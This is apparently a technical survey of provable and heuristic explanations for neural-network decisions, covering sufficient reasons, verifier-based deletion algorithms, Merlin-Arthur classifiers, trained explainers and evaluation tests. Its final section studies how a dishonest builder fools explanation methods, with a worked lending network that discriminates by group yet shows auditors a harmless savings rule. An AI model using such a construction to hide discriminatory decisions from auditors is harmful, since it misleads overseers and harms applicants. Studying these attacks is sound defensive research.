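A decision tree for the selector reads the three address bits and then one data bit, so each input follows a path through four features, and those features are a sufficient reason. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) applies this idea to arbitrary classifiers with binary features. The algorithm follows a single path through a tree that approximates the classifier, without building the rest of the tree, which could be far too large.

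To choose the next feature on the path, the algorithm measures noise sensitivity. This is the probability that the output changes if we start from a random input and redraw each bit with some small probability r. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For every feature that is still free, estimate by sampling how much fixing it would reduce the noise sensitivity, averaged over its two values.
2. Fix the feature with the largest reduction at its value in x, and add it to the set.
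3. Repeat this up to a chosen depth, always measuring the noise sensitivity of the function that remains.
4. Check by sampling whether the resulting set preserves the decision often enough. Return it if it does, and report failure if it doesn't.

This solves the problem with XOR. For y₁ XOR y₂ and r = 0.1, the noise sensitivity is 0.095. Fixing y₁ or y₂ reduces it to 0.05, while fixing an irrelevant feature leaves it unchanged. The anchors program searches greedily for the largest gain in precision, but for XOR no single feature gives any gain. Blanc and colleagues point out that the program may therefore return all d − 2 irrelevant features as well.

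The guarantee depends on C, the average size of the smallest sufficient reason over uniformly random inputs. Let ε be the permitted probability that the decision changes (so δ = 1 − ε), and let β be the permitted proportion of inputs on which the algorithm fails. For at least a proportion 1 − β of inputs, the algorithm returns a (1 − ε)-relevant set whose size is at most polynomial in C, 1/ε and 1/β. This size bound doesn't involve d, but the running time is polynomial in d as well as in the other three quantities.

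The proof needs a shallow tree that disagrees with the classifier on at most an εβ/2 fraction of inputs. A theorem by Clifford Smyth shows that such a tree exists whenever most inputs have small sufficient reasons. An earlier result on learning decision trees shows that the noise-sensitivity rule finds one that is not too deep. Since disagreements are rare on average over all paths, few inputs can follow a path on which they are common.

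The algorithm doesn't contradict the inapproximability theorem, because it may fail on the hard inputs and compares its sets with an average rather than with the smallest set for the same input. In the earlier classifier with 2,330 features, the hard input consisted only of ones, and a random input equals it with probability 2^(−2330). More than 99.9% of random inputs have a sufficient reason of three features, all zeros: one spare feature and one copy of each of the two variables in a pair where exactly one must be true.

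The theorem's guarantee is weak in practice. Multiplying the bounds in the proof gives sets of size on the order of C⁶/(εβ)³⁰. With ε = β = 0.1, this is C⁶ · 10⁶⁰, far more than the number of features in any network. The algorithm may find much smaller sets, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

A second weakness is that the guarantee only covers most *uniformly random* inputs, and better constants wouldn't fix this. A uniformly random image looks like static. Photographs are such a tiny proportion of all possible images that the algorithm could fail on every photograph and still satisfy the theorem. Blanc and colleagues name the assumptions of a uniform distribution and binary features as the main limitation of their work. They don't think these assumptions are inherently necessary, but the analysis of how well the noise-sensitivity rule learns trees relies on both.

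### Features that withstand an adversary

Real data rarely follow a distribution that anyone can write down. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) avoids this difficulty by training a new classifier together with its explanations and measuring how well they work on test data. The guarantee applies to the new classifier and its features, so the method doesn't explain an existing network's decisions.

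The classifier, Arthur, sees only part of the input. A program called Merlin selects a small part, such as a few pixels, to help Arthur name the correct class. A second program, Morgana, also selects a part but tries to make Arthur name the wrong class. Arthur isn't told which program made the selection and may answer "don't know". A "feature" here is the whole selected part, including its values.

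Morgana is there to prevent Merlin and Arthur from agreeing on a code. Suppose the task is to distinguish boats from islands and every picture contains both sea and sky. Merlin could show Arthur the sea when the picture contains a boat and the sky when it contains an island. Arthur would always be right, although neither feature is evidence for either class. But Morgana could show him the sky in a picture of a boat and fool him every time, so he learns to answer "don't know" to both. Merlin then has to find features that distinguish the two classes.

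The guarantee is a lower bound on Merlin's average precision. The precision of a feature is the probability that a random data point containing it belongs to the same class as the input it came from. The bound uses two error rates that one can measure on test data. Let ε_c be the probability that Arthur fails to name the correct class from Merlin's feature, and ε_s the probability that Morgana fools him, each for the worse of the two classes. Then

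average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The relative success rate α compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed on inputs that contain one of Merlin's convincing features. An optimal Morgana would have to search every possible selection, which is feasible for a table with 14 columns (only 3,432 sets of seven) but not for images. The theorem therefore requires only that Morgana be about as good as Merlin at finding these features.

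The remaining quantity, κ, is the asymmetric feature correlation. It is large if a group of features is concentrated in a few inputs of one class but spread over many inputs of the other. The example in Wäldchen and colleagues' paper has 14 pictures. The first class contains six pictures with one fish each and one picture with six fruits. The second contains six pictures with one fruit each and one picture with all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second.

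This code works for 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can exploit it only in the other two. But each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so its precision is only 1/2. Both ε_c and ε_s are 1/7, κ is 6, and α and B are 1. The formula gives a lower bound of about 0.36, which is correct but uninformative. Wrongly assuming that κ is 1 would give a bound of 0.71. With 99 fish and 99 fruits instead of six of each, both error rates fall to 1%, and the same mistake gives a bound of 0.98, although the precision is still 1/2.

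The strength of the bound therefore depends on what we know about κ. If ε_c = 0.05, ε_s = 0.01 and α = B = 1, it guarantees a precision of 0.94 for κ = 1, 0.85 for κ = 10 and only 0.44 for κ = 100. The value of κ is at most the number of possible features in an input, which is about d for rectangles of a given size in an image but about 2^d for arbitrary sets of pixels. Wäldchen and colleagues concede that they can't currently confirm that a dataset has a small κ. They conjecture that even when κ is large, it would be computationally hard for Merlin to find the features responsible. If so, this hardness would help the guarantee, but nobody has proved the conjecture.

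They tested whether the method exposes hidden discrimination, using census data with 12 features. They trained Arthur to accept only men, allowed Merlin to show a single feature, and penalised him for showing "sex". When they ignored Morgana, a moderate penalty was enough to hide the bias: Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur learned to infer sex from these features. When they required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to showing "sex" despite the same penalty. A penalty almost three times as large made him hide it again, but accuracy fell to 0.45, so Arthur no longer discriminated reliably. They had removed marital status and relationship from the data because both correlate strongly with sex. Merlin can use these columns to convey a person's sex if they are included, and someone still has to judge whether that is discrimination.

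A second experiment used pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. The calculated bound assumed that κ and α were no obstacle, and it stayed below the measured precision in every setup. It was close for large selections of pixels but dropped sharply for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two classes. The measured precision is uncertain because few images share the same selected pixels. One feature of a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them fours. If these were independent draws, a true precision as low as 0.8 would still produce this result about one time in twenty.

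## What can be guaranteed for an unrestricted network on a single input?

Given a solver for verification queries and enough time, a program can guarantee a subset-minimal sufficient reason for any ReLU network and any input by using the deletion algorithm, which removes one feature at a time. Refaeli and colleagues note that most methods with guarantees for neural networks still work this way. The result may be much larger than the smallest sufficient reason, but for a single input a program can sometimes prove that the difference is small.

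### The deletion algorithm

The algorithm goes through the features in some order. For each feature, it uses one verification query to check whether the decision can change if this feature and all the features freed so far may vary. If the solver proves that it can't, the feature stays free. Otherwise the algorithm fixes the feature permanently. After d queries, the fixed features form a subset-minimal sufficient reason.

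The algorithm needs only one pass over the features. If it fixes a feature because some input changes the decision, that same input would still rule out freeing the feature at the end.

The result depends on the order. Take the five-feature version of an earlier classifier,

Φ(y) = y₁ OR (y₂ AND y₃ AND y₄ AND y₅)

on the input of all ones, and compare two orders:

| Query | Order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
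|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free feature 1 | Free feature 5 |
| 2 | Fix feature 2, since y₁ = y₂ = 0 gives 0 | Free feature 4 |
| 3 | Fix feature 3 | Free feature 3 |
| 4 | Fix feature 4 | Free feature 2 |
| 5 | Fix feature 5 | Fix feature 1, since all zeros gives 0 |
| Result | Features 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Feature 1 |

Both results are subset-minimal, and the difference in size grows with the number of features.

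*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) chooses the order by sensitivity. It changes each feature separately, measures how far the network's confidence in its decision falls, and tries to free the least sensitive features first. On MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, this gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. But the heuristic has no guarantee. In the example, changing any single feature leaves the output at 1, so all five features are equally sensitive and the order remains arbitrary.

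Each fixed feature also has a counterfactual explanation that requires no extra computation, namely the input that the solver found when the algorithm tried to free that feature.

### Why one pass is not enough below δ = 1

When δ < 1, freeing a feature can raise the probability that the decision stays the same, so a feature that had to stay fixed early on may be unnecessary by the end.

Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider (2026), in *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models*, give a small classifier that shows the problem. It is a decision list, in which the first rule that applies determines the output:

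- If x = 1 and y = 1, the output is 0.
- Otherwise, if x = 0 and z = 0, the output is 1.
- Otherwise, if y = 0 and z = 1, the output is 0.
- Otherwise, the output is 1.

The input x = 0, y = 0, z = 1 gives 0. Suppose that δ = 3/4 and the algorithm tries the features in the order y, x, z:

| Feature to free | Features still fixed | Probability of keeping the decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | x and z | 1/2 | Keep y fixed |
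| x | y and z | 1 | Free x |
| z | y | 1/2 | Keep z fixed |

The algorithm returns y and z, but z alone keeps the decision with probability 3/4, so the result isn't subset-minimal. Fixing y was necessary only while x was also fixed.

In this case a second pass would free y, but more passes don't always help, as the earlier decision tree of Arenas and colleagues showed. The sampling check can't solve this problem either, since the algorithm fails even with exact probabilities.

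### How far verification scales

The deletion algorithm can be slow because each of its queries can take exponential time. According to Wu and colleagues, the networks that Ignatiev and colleagues explained in 2019 had a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons and distinguished only two handwritten digits. VeriX made larger networks feasible partly by weakening the guarantee, which holds only if each free feature stays within a small distance ε of its original value. With ε at 5% of the brightness range, an MNIST explanation took 175 seconds on average. For GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, ε was 0.5%, and an explanation took 854 seconds and contained 357 pixels.

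A sound verifier proves only true statements, and a complete one can prove every true statement. Soundness ensures that the result is a sufficient reason, but subset-minimality also requires completeness. An incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown", and the algorithm then has to keep the feature fixed. When Wu and colleagues used an incomplete verifier on MNIST, the average time fell to 106 seconds, but the average explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels.

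*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the queries by running them on a smaller network. The method merges neurons that behave similarly and replaces their exact values with intervals wide enough to cover the error this introduces. The smaller network therefore gives a range for each class's score that always contains the original network's score. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the decision can't change in the original network either.

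If the ranges overlap, the program looks for an input that changes the small network's decision and tries it on the original. If the original's decision changes too, the feature has to stay fixed. Otherwise the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The paper illustrates this with a network that has three inputs and three hidden neurons, using a simplified way of merging:

| Hidden neurons | Features fixed | Score of the predicted class | Score of the other class | Result |
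|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 2 and 3 | 46 to 55 | 15 to 22 | Proved |
| All merged | 2 and 3 | 31 to 59 | 12 to 28 | Proved |
| All merged | 3 | 17 to 59 | 4 to 28 | Undecided |
| Two merged | 3 | 37 to 55 | 8 to 22 | Proved |

The method saves time because it can settle most features using small networks. In the experiments, the program started with 10% of the neurons and added another 10% at each refinement. The table compares the method with ordinary deletion on average time for a complete run and on average explanation size when both stop at a time limit. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs.

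| Dataset and network | ε | Time, ordinary | Time, merged | Time limit | Pixels at the limit, ordinary | Pixels at the limit, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, seven hidden layers of 200 neurons | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 of 784 | 204 of 784 |
| CIFAR-10, two convolutional and two dense hidden layers | 0.001 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 of 1,024 | 308 of 1,024 |
| GTSRB, two convolutional layers and one dense hidden layer | 0.01 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 |

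Only the CIFAR-10 network, whose largest layer has about 4.2 million weights, uses ReLUs. The other two use sigmoids, which are smooth, so the verifier can only enclose their outputs approximately. Bassan and colleagues prove that their algorithm returns the same subset-minimal set as ordinary deletion, but the proof assumes exact answers on the original network. With approximate answers, the set is still sufficient but may contain superfluous pixels.

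Even the faster method takes almost three hours on one traffic sign, largely because it still tests the pixels one after another. It can't test each pixel separately and then free all those that pass, because features that can each vary alone may change the decision when they vary together. In the five-feature example, this happens when features 1 and 2 both become 0.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many features at once by using more of the verifier's output. For each rival class, the verifier calculates a linear function of the input that is an upper bound on the rival's lead over the predicted class. From this bound, one can calculate how much each free feature could add to the lead, and the contributions add up as they do for a linear classifier. Suppose there is one rival, the bound puts it at least 5 points behind when nothing varies, and four features could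 contribute 1, 1, 2 and 4 points. The program can free the first three together because they contribute at most 4 points in total.

With several rivals, a batch must satisfy one such condition for each. Choosing the largest batch is then NP-hard, so FAME chooses greedily. The linear bounds also loosen as more features vary, so FAME calculates them for regions where only a limited number of features change, frees a batch, and recalculates the bounds for the remaining features. Finally, it uses the same incomplete verifier to test the features that are left.

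Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, a successor of VeriX that finds batches of superfluous features by binary search. They used ε = 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB, on a machine with an Apple M2 Pro processor:

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
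| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

The text describes FAME's explanations as consistently smaller, but on the fully connected GTSRB network they are larger. This is possible because a subset-minimal explanation need not be the smallest one. On the same network, a single round of freeing left 243 pixels on average, while repeated rounds left 333. This is harder to explain, since further rounds can only free more pixels, but the two averages may cover different images.

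FAME's explanations were already close to subset-minimal, since the final run of VeriX+ removed fewer than nine pixels from them on average. Boumazouza and colleagues also applied FAME to a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and describe the results as the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture. Exact solvers can't handle that network, so subset-minimality holds only relative to the linear bounds.

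### What a small neighbourhood leaves out

Limiting the changes to ε weakens the guarantee. A set S is then sufficient if the decision stays the same for every input that agrees with x on S and differs from x by at most ε in each other feature. The guarantee covers a black pixel outside S turning slightly grey, but not one turning white. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) keeps the stronger definition, in which features outside S can take any value in their range.

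The weaker definition has an advantage for images, because allowing only small changes rules out most adversarial patches. But if ε is too small, the explanation becomes empty. Wu and colleagues show an MNIST zero for which no 1% change to the pixels can alter the decision, so the empty set is a sufficient reason and gives no information about which pixels matter. More pixels have to stay fixed as ε increases to 5%, 10% and 100%. Wu and colleagues suggest showing users this whole progression instead of choosing one value.

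The value of ε = 0.001 for CIFAR-10 is very small. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, which are about 0.004 apart if the values run from 0 to 1. In that case, no free pixel can change by even one level, so the guarantee covers no ordinary image file except the original. At ε = 0.01, a free pixel can change by up to two levels, and at ε = 0.05 by up to twelve.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* proves that finding the smallest set is still Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks with real-valued inputs, even when the other features can move only within a neighbourhood of x.

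### Proving that a set is nearly the smallest

No fast algorithm can guarantee a good approximation factor for every network and input, but contrastive sets may still make it possible to prove a factor for a particular case. For δ = 1, a set C is contrastive if changing only features in C can alter the decision. Every sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from C, because otherwise the features in C could still change and alter the decision. If we find four contrastive sets, no two of which share a feature, every sufficient reason has at least four features. A sufficient reason with 12 features is then at most three times as large as the smallest.

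The deletion algorithm produces contrastive sets as it runs. Take the three-zeros classifier again, with the input 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 and the order from bit 1 to bit 8. The algorithm frees bits 1, 2 and 3, fixes 4, 5 and 6, and frees 7 and 8. Three changes show why it had to fix these bits:

- Changing bit 4 alone removes every run of three zeros.
- So does changing bit 5 alone.
- So does changing bits 3 and 6 together.

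The sets {4}, {5} and {3, 6} have no bits in common, so every sufficient reason has at least three bits, and the result {4, 5, 6} is as small as possible. A solver may return an input with unnecessary changes, but a program can undo them one at a time as long as the decision remains different. This takes only ordinary runs of the network, so the lower bound doesn't depend on the verifier.

Contrastive sets can also lead to a smaller explanation. In the example with five features, the bad order returned features 2, 3, 4 and 5, and its queries produced the contrastive sets {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {1, 5}. Feature 1 belongs to all of them. One more query proves that feature 1 is sufficient by itself, and no non-empty set can be smaller.

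In general, a program finds the smallest set that contains at least one feature from every contrastive set found so far, then checks whether that set is sufficient. If so, the set is a smallest sufficient reason. If not, the solver's counterexample provides a new contrastive set, and the program repeats the process. The number of rounds can be exponential, and Wu and colleagues write that such methods often fail to finish for large models. Stopping early still gives a valid lower bound on the size of the smallest sufficient reason. Boumazouza and colleagues credit Bassan and Katz with deriving provable bounds on explanation size for neural networks in 2023.

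For images, the bound from separate contrastive sets may be weak. Suppose that changing the decision always requires small changes to at least 50 pixels. A 784-pixel image then has room for at most 15 contrastive sets with no pixels in common. Even if a sufficient reason of 224 pixels were the smallest possible, the bound could show only that it is at most 15 times as large as the smallest.

### Networks trained to give their own reasons

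Another way to avoid the long search is to train a new network that returns a set of features along with its decision. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* calls this sufficient subset training. The network has an extra output between 0 and 1 for every feature, and the features whose outputs reach 0.5 form the set S. During training, each input passes through the network twice. The second time, the features in S keep their values and the program replaces all the others. Training then minimises

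prediction loss + λ · faithfulness loss + ξ · size loss.

The prediction loss penalises wrong classifications. The faithfulness loss penalises the network if the second pass gives a different class from the first, and the size loss is the sum of the extra outputs. The experiments used λ = 1 and adjusted ξ, since a larger ξ gives smaller but less reliable sets. The replacement values can be a fixed baseline, random values, or the result of an adversarial attack that tries to change the decision by moving the other features by at most ε.

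The results include these, where "preserved" is the percentage of test inputs whose decision survived the replacement:

| Task and network | Replacement | Features in S | Preserved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, feed-forward | Attack, ε = 0.12 | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Attack, ε = 0.12 | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 | Attack, ε = 0.12 | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7 |
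| Film reviews, BERT | Placeholder word | 28.96% | 98.05% | −0.89 |
| Film reviews, BERT | Random words | 49.7% | 95.67% | −0.87 |

The network returns each explanation in a millisecond or less. These networks are also much larger than the ones that VeriX and FAME explain. However, the paper's theorems only prove that finding smallest sets is hard, not that the sets returned by the trained networks are sufficient, subset-minimal or close to the smallest size.

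A successful attack proves that a set is not sufficient, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is, because a better attack might succeed. At least 19% of the ImageNet explanations are therefore wrong by that standard. When Wu and colleagues tested the anchors program, the result depended heavily on how many replacements they tried. They replaced the background of 100 MNIST explanations with parts of other images. With ten replacements per explanation, 85 of the explanations survived, but with 1,000, only 37 did.

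The figures for anchors also differ greatly between papers. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, 97.5% of anchors' MNIST explanations survived the attack at ε = 0.12. In their 2025 paper on merging neurons, Bassan and colleagues found only 25% of them sufficient at ε = 0.01, which allows much smaller changes. The networks were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to treat surviving an attack as proof of sufficiency.

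The attack may also have been too weak to test the choice of features. On an ordinary MNIST network, another program's explanations survived 98% of the time with 2.35% of the pixels fixed. The comparison doesn't include how often the decision survives with no pixels fixed, which would help show whether the attack was too weak.

The set sizes can also be misleading. On MNIST with a fixed baseline, the sets approach half of all features as ξ goes to zero. The paper attributes this to the threshold of 0.5 and the random starting weights, which select an arbitrary half. The sets for film reviews with random words are also close to half of all features, so they may be partly arbitrary.

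This method lacks Morgana, the adversary used in training Merlin-Arthur classifiers, so the network could encode the class in its choice of features.

A program could still turn one of these explanations into a guarantee by checking that the set is sufficient. With a fixed baseline, a single run of the network checks this exactly. For a neighbourhood of size ε, the check takes one verification query. If that query succeeds, the deletion algorithm can make the set subset-minimal with one more query per pixel in the set. On MNIST, that is about 11 queries on average, compared with 784 when the algorithm starts from the full image. However, these queries are among the hardest because almost every pixel is free to vary.

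## What does a worst-case result say about networks trained on real data?

A worst-case theorem shows that every fast program fails on at least one network and input, but that may be a network nobody ever trains. The theorem doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to explain, so its practical importance is open to dispute.

### The case for ignoring the theorem

The networks in the hardness proofs are built by hand from formulas. Training a network on photographs or loan records involves no such construction, so there is no obvious reason why the trained network should contain a hard formula.

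Complexity theory also can't prove that one given network is hard, because its classes describe how running time grows over an infinite family of problems. For a single network with d binary features, some table lists a smallest relevant set for each of the 2^d inputs, and a program containing that table answers every question about the network correctly and fast. Nobody could compute the table for an image classifier, but the argument only requires that it exists.

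Finally, people regularly solve many optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general. Wäldchen and colleagues point this out in the 2019 version of their paper, where they call their result "a worst-case analysis" that doesn't rule out success in practice. They also think the result strongly suggests that anything better than a heuristic will need further restrictions on the problem.

### Why success on tests is not a guarantee

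These arguments are reasons for optimism, but they don't guarantee anything. A guarantee needs a stated property that trained networks have and the hard networks lack, and a proof that some fast algorithm works whenever the property holds. Monotonicity is usable because a builder can enforce it by banning negative weights, but nobody knows what training on photographs implies about the weights, so it can't play the same role in a proof. In 2021, Wäldchen and colleagues concluded that the restrictions would have to depend on the structure of the training data, and that these are "not yet well enough understood". In the meantime, they recommended heuristics and thorough numerical tests.

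Training can evidently also produce a network that computes a Boolean formula if the data require it. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) describes networks trained on randomly constructed formulas with three to ten variables until the loss reached 0%. Such formulas are much too small to be hard, since ten variables have only 1,024 settings.

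Tests can give a useful bound on how often a program fails. If it succeeds on 50 out of 50 randomly chosen images, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 6% of similar images. This bound applies only to the same network and to images from the same source.

Success is also hard to define. A set that passes the sampling check may still be much larger than necessary, and nobody knows the smallest size for large networks. Tests therefore mostly compare programs with one another.

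### Rate-Distortion Explanation

Macdonald and colleagues argued in 2019 that the hardness results justify the use of heuristics, and proposed one called Rate-Distortion Explanation (RDE). (Strictly speaking, hardness explains why a heuristic comes without a guarantee. It is no evidence that a particular heuristic works well.)

RDE doesn't choose a set of features. It gives each feature a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 and uses the score to mix the feature's real value with random noise nᵢ:

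yᵢ = sᵢxᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)nᵢ.

A score of 1 keeps the feature and a score of 0 replaces it completely. The program then looks for the scores that minimise

D(s) + λ‖s‖₁,

where D(s) is again half the expected squared change in the network's output, and ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the scores, which replaces the number of features in the set. The constant λ sets the price of relevance.

A linear example shows the effect of λ. Take the output 2y₁ + y₂ + ½y₃, the input (0, 0, 0), and independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

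D(s) = ½[4(1 − s₁)² + (1 − s₂)² + ¼(1 − s₃)²],

and with λ = 0.5 the best scores are 0.875, 0.5 and 0. The third feature has some influence on the output, but not enough to be worth its price.

For a deep network, the program needs the mean and variance of the output, because D(s) is half the squared difference between Φ(x) and the mean, plus half the variance. RDE estimates both by passing Gaussian distributions through the layers. If the input of a ReLU has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of its output is

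σ f(μ/σ) + μ F(μ/σ),

where f is the standard bell curve and F is the area under it to the left of a point. A similar formula gives the variance. The program then treats the output as Gaussian too, which is only an approximation, and continues with the next layer.

The two versions differ in how they handle correlations between neurons. The diagonal version ignores them. Suppose two neurons both compute ϱ(z), where z has mean 0 and variance 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the diagonal version gives it a variance of 0.68. The low-rank version keeps an approximate record of the correlations and correctly gives a variance of 0, although it gives each neuron a variance of 0.25, when the true value is 0.34.

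Gradient descent then adjusts the scores, which start at 0.2 for every feature. It stops at a point where small adjustments no longer help, but this point is not guaranteed to be close to the best one.

### How RDE performed

Macdonald and colleagues compared RDE with seven other methods, including SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around the input) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes relevance backwards through the layers. For each method, they fixed the features in order of relevance, randomised the rest and recorded how quickly the distortion fell as more features were fixed.

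| | MNIST | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Handwritten digits | Colour photographs |
| Network | Small convolutional network, 99% accurate | VGG-16, 93.5% accurate |
| Images tested | 50 | 50 |
| Random samples per image | 512 | 64 |
| Result for RDE | Distortion fell fastest | Fell fastest at low rates, but not the lowest at all rates |

The rate is the share of features that are fixed. Macdonald and colleagues expected the weaker result at higher rates on STL-10 because RDE singles out a few features and leaves most of the others unranked.

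The evidence is fairly thin. The researchers tested one network per dataset and chose the settings by trying them on a single image from each. With 64 samples, an estimated proportion for one image can be off by 0.17 at 95% confidence, though averaging over 50 images reduces this error a lot. A bigger concern is that the test measures distortion, which RDE minimises and the other methods do not. In his doctoral thesis, *The Reliability of Deep Learning for Signal and Image Processing*, Macdonald defends the measure by arguing that it comes from questions practitioners want relevance maps to answer. If so, the comparison is fair, but a user with a different question may prefer a method that scored worse.

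In 2021, Macdonald and colleagues improved RDE by replacing the price λ with a fixed limit k on the sum of the scores. Their Frank-Wolfe algorithm repeatedly finds the k features whose scores would reduce the distortion fastest if raised, and moves part of the way towards selecting just those features. The resulting maps did well near the chosen k and less well at other sizes. Two further variants deal with this:

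- The multi-rate variant solves the problem for several values of k and averages the results. For STL-10 it used 15 values between 2,000 and 50,000.
- The ordering variant looks directly for the ranking with the lowest average distortion over all sizes. It works with a table of d² numbers, which would be about 23 billion for the 150,528 features of an STL-10 image, so the researchers used it only on MNIST.

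The ordering variant did best on MNIST, and the multi-rate variant beat the original RDE at every rate on STL-10. The comparison reused the networks and the older methods' results from the 2019 experiments, so it wasn't an independent replication.

Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), two of whom were involved in this work, gave a less favourable assessment in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*. They looked at the maps themselves and found that some create features that the photograph doesn't contain. For one photograph of a bird, all the Frank-Wolfe variants selected pixels whose outline forms a new bird's head. A patch of black pixels has a visible shape when random noise surrounds it, and the network responds to that shape.

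Such a set passes the test because it keeps the decision "bird" when everything else is random, and so has low distortion. But it doesn't show which part of the photograph the network used. Even a perfect algorithm for finding smallest relevant sets could return a set like this.

Filling in realistic values would remove the artificial head, because the surroundings of a black patch would probably be black too. But nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, and realistic filling can hide faults. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a classifier that is meant to recognise boats but recognises water instead. If every realistic completion of a boat includes water, fixing only the boat's pixels preserves the decision, and the classifier seems to work. Random filling would reveal that the decision depends on the water.

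The 2022 paper proposes training networks to accept incomplete inputs, so that a program can hide a feature without inventing a value for it. The researchers did this for Connect Four by hiding the colours of some pieces during training, which made the network a weaker player. Against a standard search program that simulated 1,000 games per move, a network trained with up to half the colours hidden won 66% of its games, compared with 94% for a network trained on full information. They also found that training on hidden inputs isn't enough if the network learns the wrong objective.

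### Tests with known answers

*Quantus* (2022) presents a toolkit for evaluating explanations, but calls this evaluation an unsolved problem and notes that there is generally no correct answer to compare explanations with. One way around this is to build a network for which the answer is known. Macdonald's 2020 workshop paper does this by expressing a Boolean function with known prime implicants as a network, then examines which relevance maps highlight those implicants.

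The three-zeros classifier shows that such a test can be hard to pass even when the network is tiny. On the input 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 0, two of its first-layer neurons detect a run of zeros, so the last ReLU receives 1 − 2 = −1 and is off. Small changes to the input leave it off, so the gradient is zero for all eight bits and a gradient map is blank, even though bits 3, 4 and 5 are enough to determine the decision.

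*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* uses a different correct answer, called responsibility. A feature has full responsibility if changing it alone flips the decision, and less if other features have to change first. In the three-zeros example, bits 4 and 5 have responsibility 1, while bits 3 and 6 have ½ because they flip the decision only together. The results for non-monotone formulas include these, where 0 is a perfect match:

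| Method | 3 variables | 10 variables |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.021 | 0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.071 | 0.105 |
| DeepLift | 0.073 | 0.109 |
| Gradient | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.139 | 0.269 |
| Input × gradient | 0.319 | 0.342 |

B-ReX is the paper's own method and is designed to estimate responsibility, so it has the same advantage here that RDE had in the distortion test. The Shapley values score poorly because they measure something else. A method that always found the smallest relevant sets wouldn't match responsibility exactly either. For the three-zeros classifier, fixing the two bits with the highest responsibility preserves the decision with probability 3/4, slightly less than the 25/32 from fixing bits 3 and 4.

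The ranking of methods also changes from one test to another. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) tested a ReLU network on artificial climate-like data with known attributions. On one example, input × gradient was among the best methods, with a correlation of 0.8 to 0.85 with the known attributions, while the plain gradient reached about 0.03. In the Boolean test, the plain gradient did much better than input × gradient. This may be because input × gradient gives zero for every feature whose value is 0, even if that value determines the decision. Integrated Gradients did well in both tests, but two tests are limited evidence.

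### When the builder is an adversary

If a network's builder is honest, a hard or misleading case arises only by accident, but a builder with something to hide can create one on purpose. A low failure rate on ordinary networks therefore doesn't show that an explanation of a dishonest builder's network is reliable.

Several groups have built networks of this kind. Wäldchen and colleagues (2022) list attacks by Slack and colleagues (2020) on LIME and a version of SHAP, and by Anders and colleagues (2020) on gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and LRP. In each attack, the builder replaces the model with another that makes the same decisions on realistic inputs but behaves differently on unrealistic ones. Most explanation methods rely on unrealistic inputs in some way.

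A small example, which is not taken from these papers, shows how this works. A lender approves only members of a favoured group (r = 1) and wants to give the impression that savings (z = 1) are what counts. The application also contains ten bits for the applicant's region, and in every real application exactly one of them is 1. If t is the sum of these ten bits, let

g = ϱ(t) − 2ϱ(t − 1) + ϱ(t − 2)

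and let the output be ϱ(r + g − 1) + ϱ(z − g). For a real application, g = 1 and the output is r. Otherwise g = 0 and the output is z. Ten random bits contain exactly one 1 with a probability of only about 1%, so a program that randomises the region sees the harmless rule almost every time. For an approved applicant with r = z = 1, it finds:

| | Group | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of keeping the decision if only this feature is fixed | 0.505 | 0.995 |
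| Shapley value | 0.11 | 0.39 |

All these numbers are exact. The smallest 0.99-relevant set is savings alone, although savings never affect a real decision.

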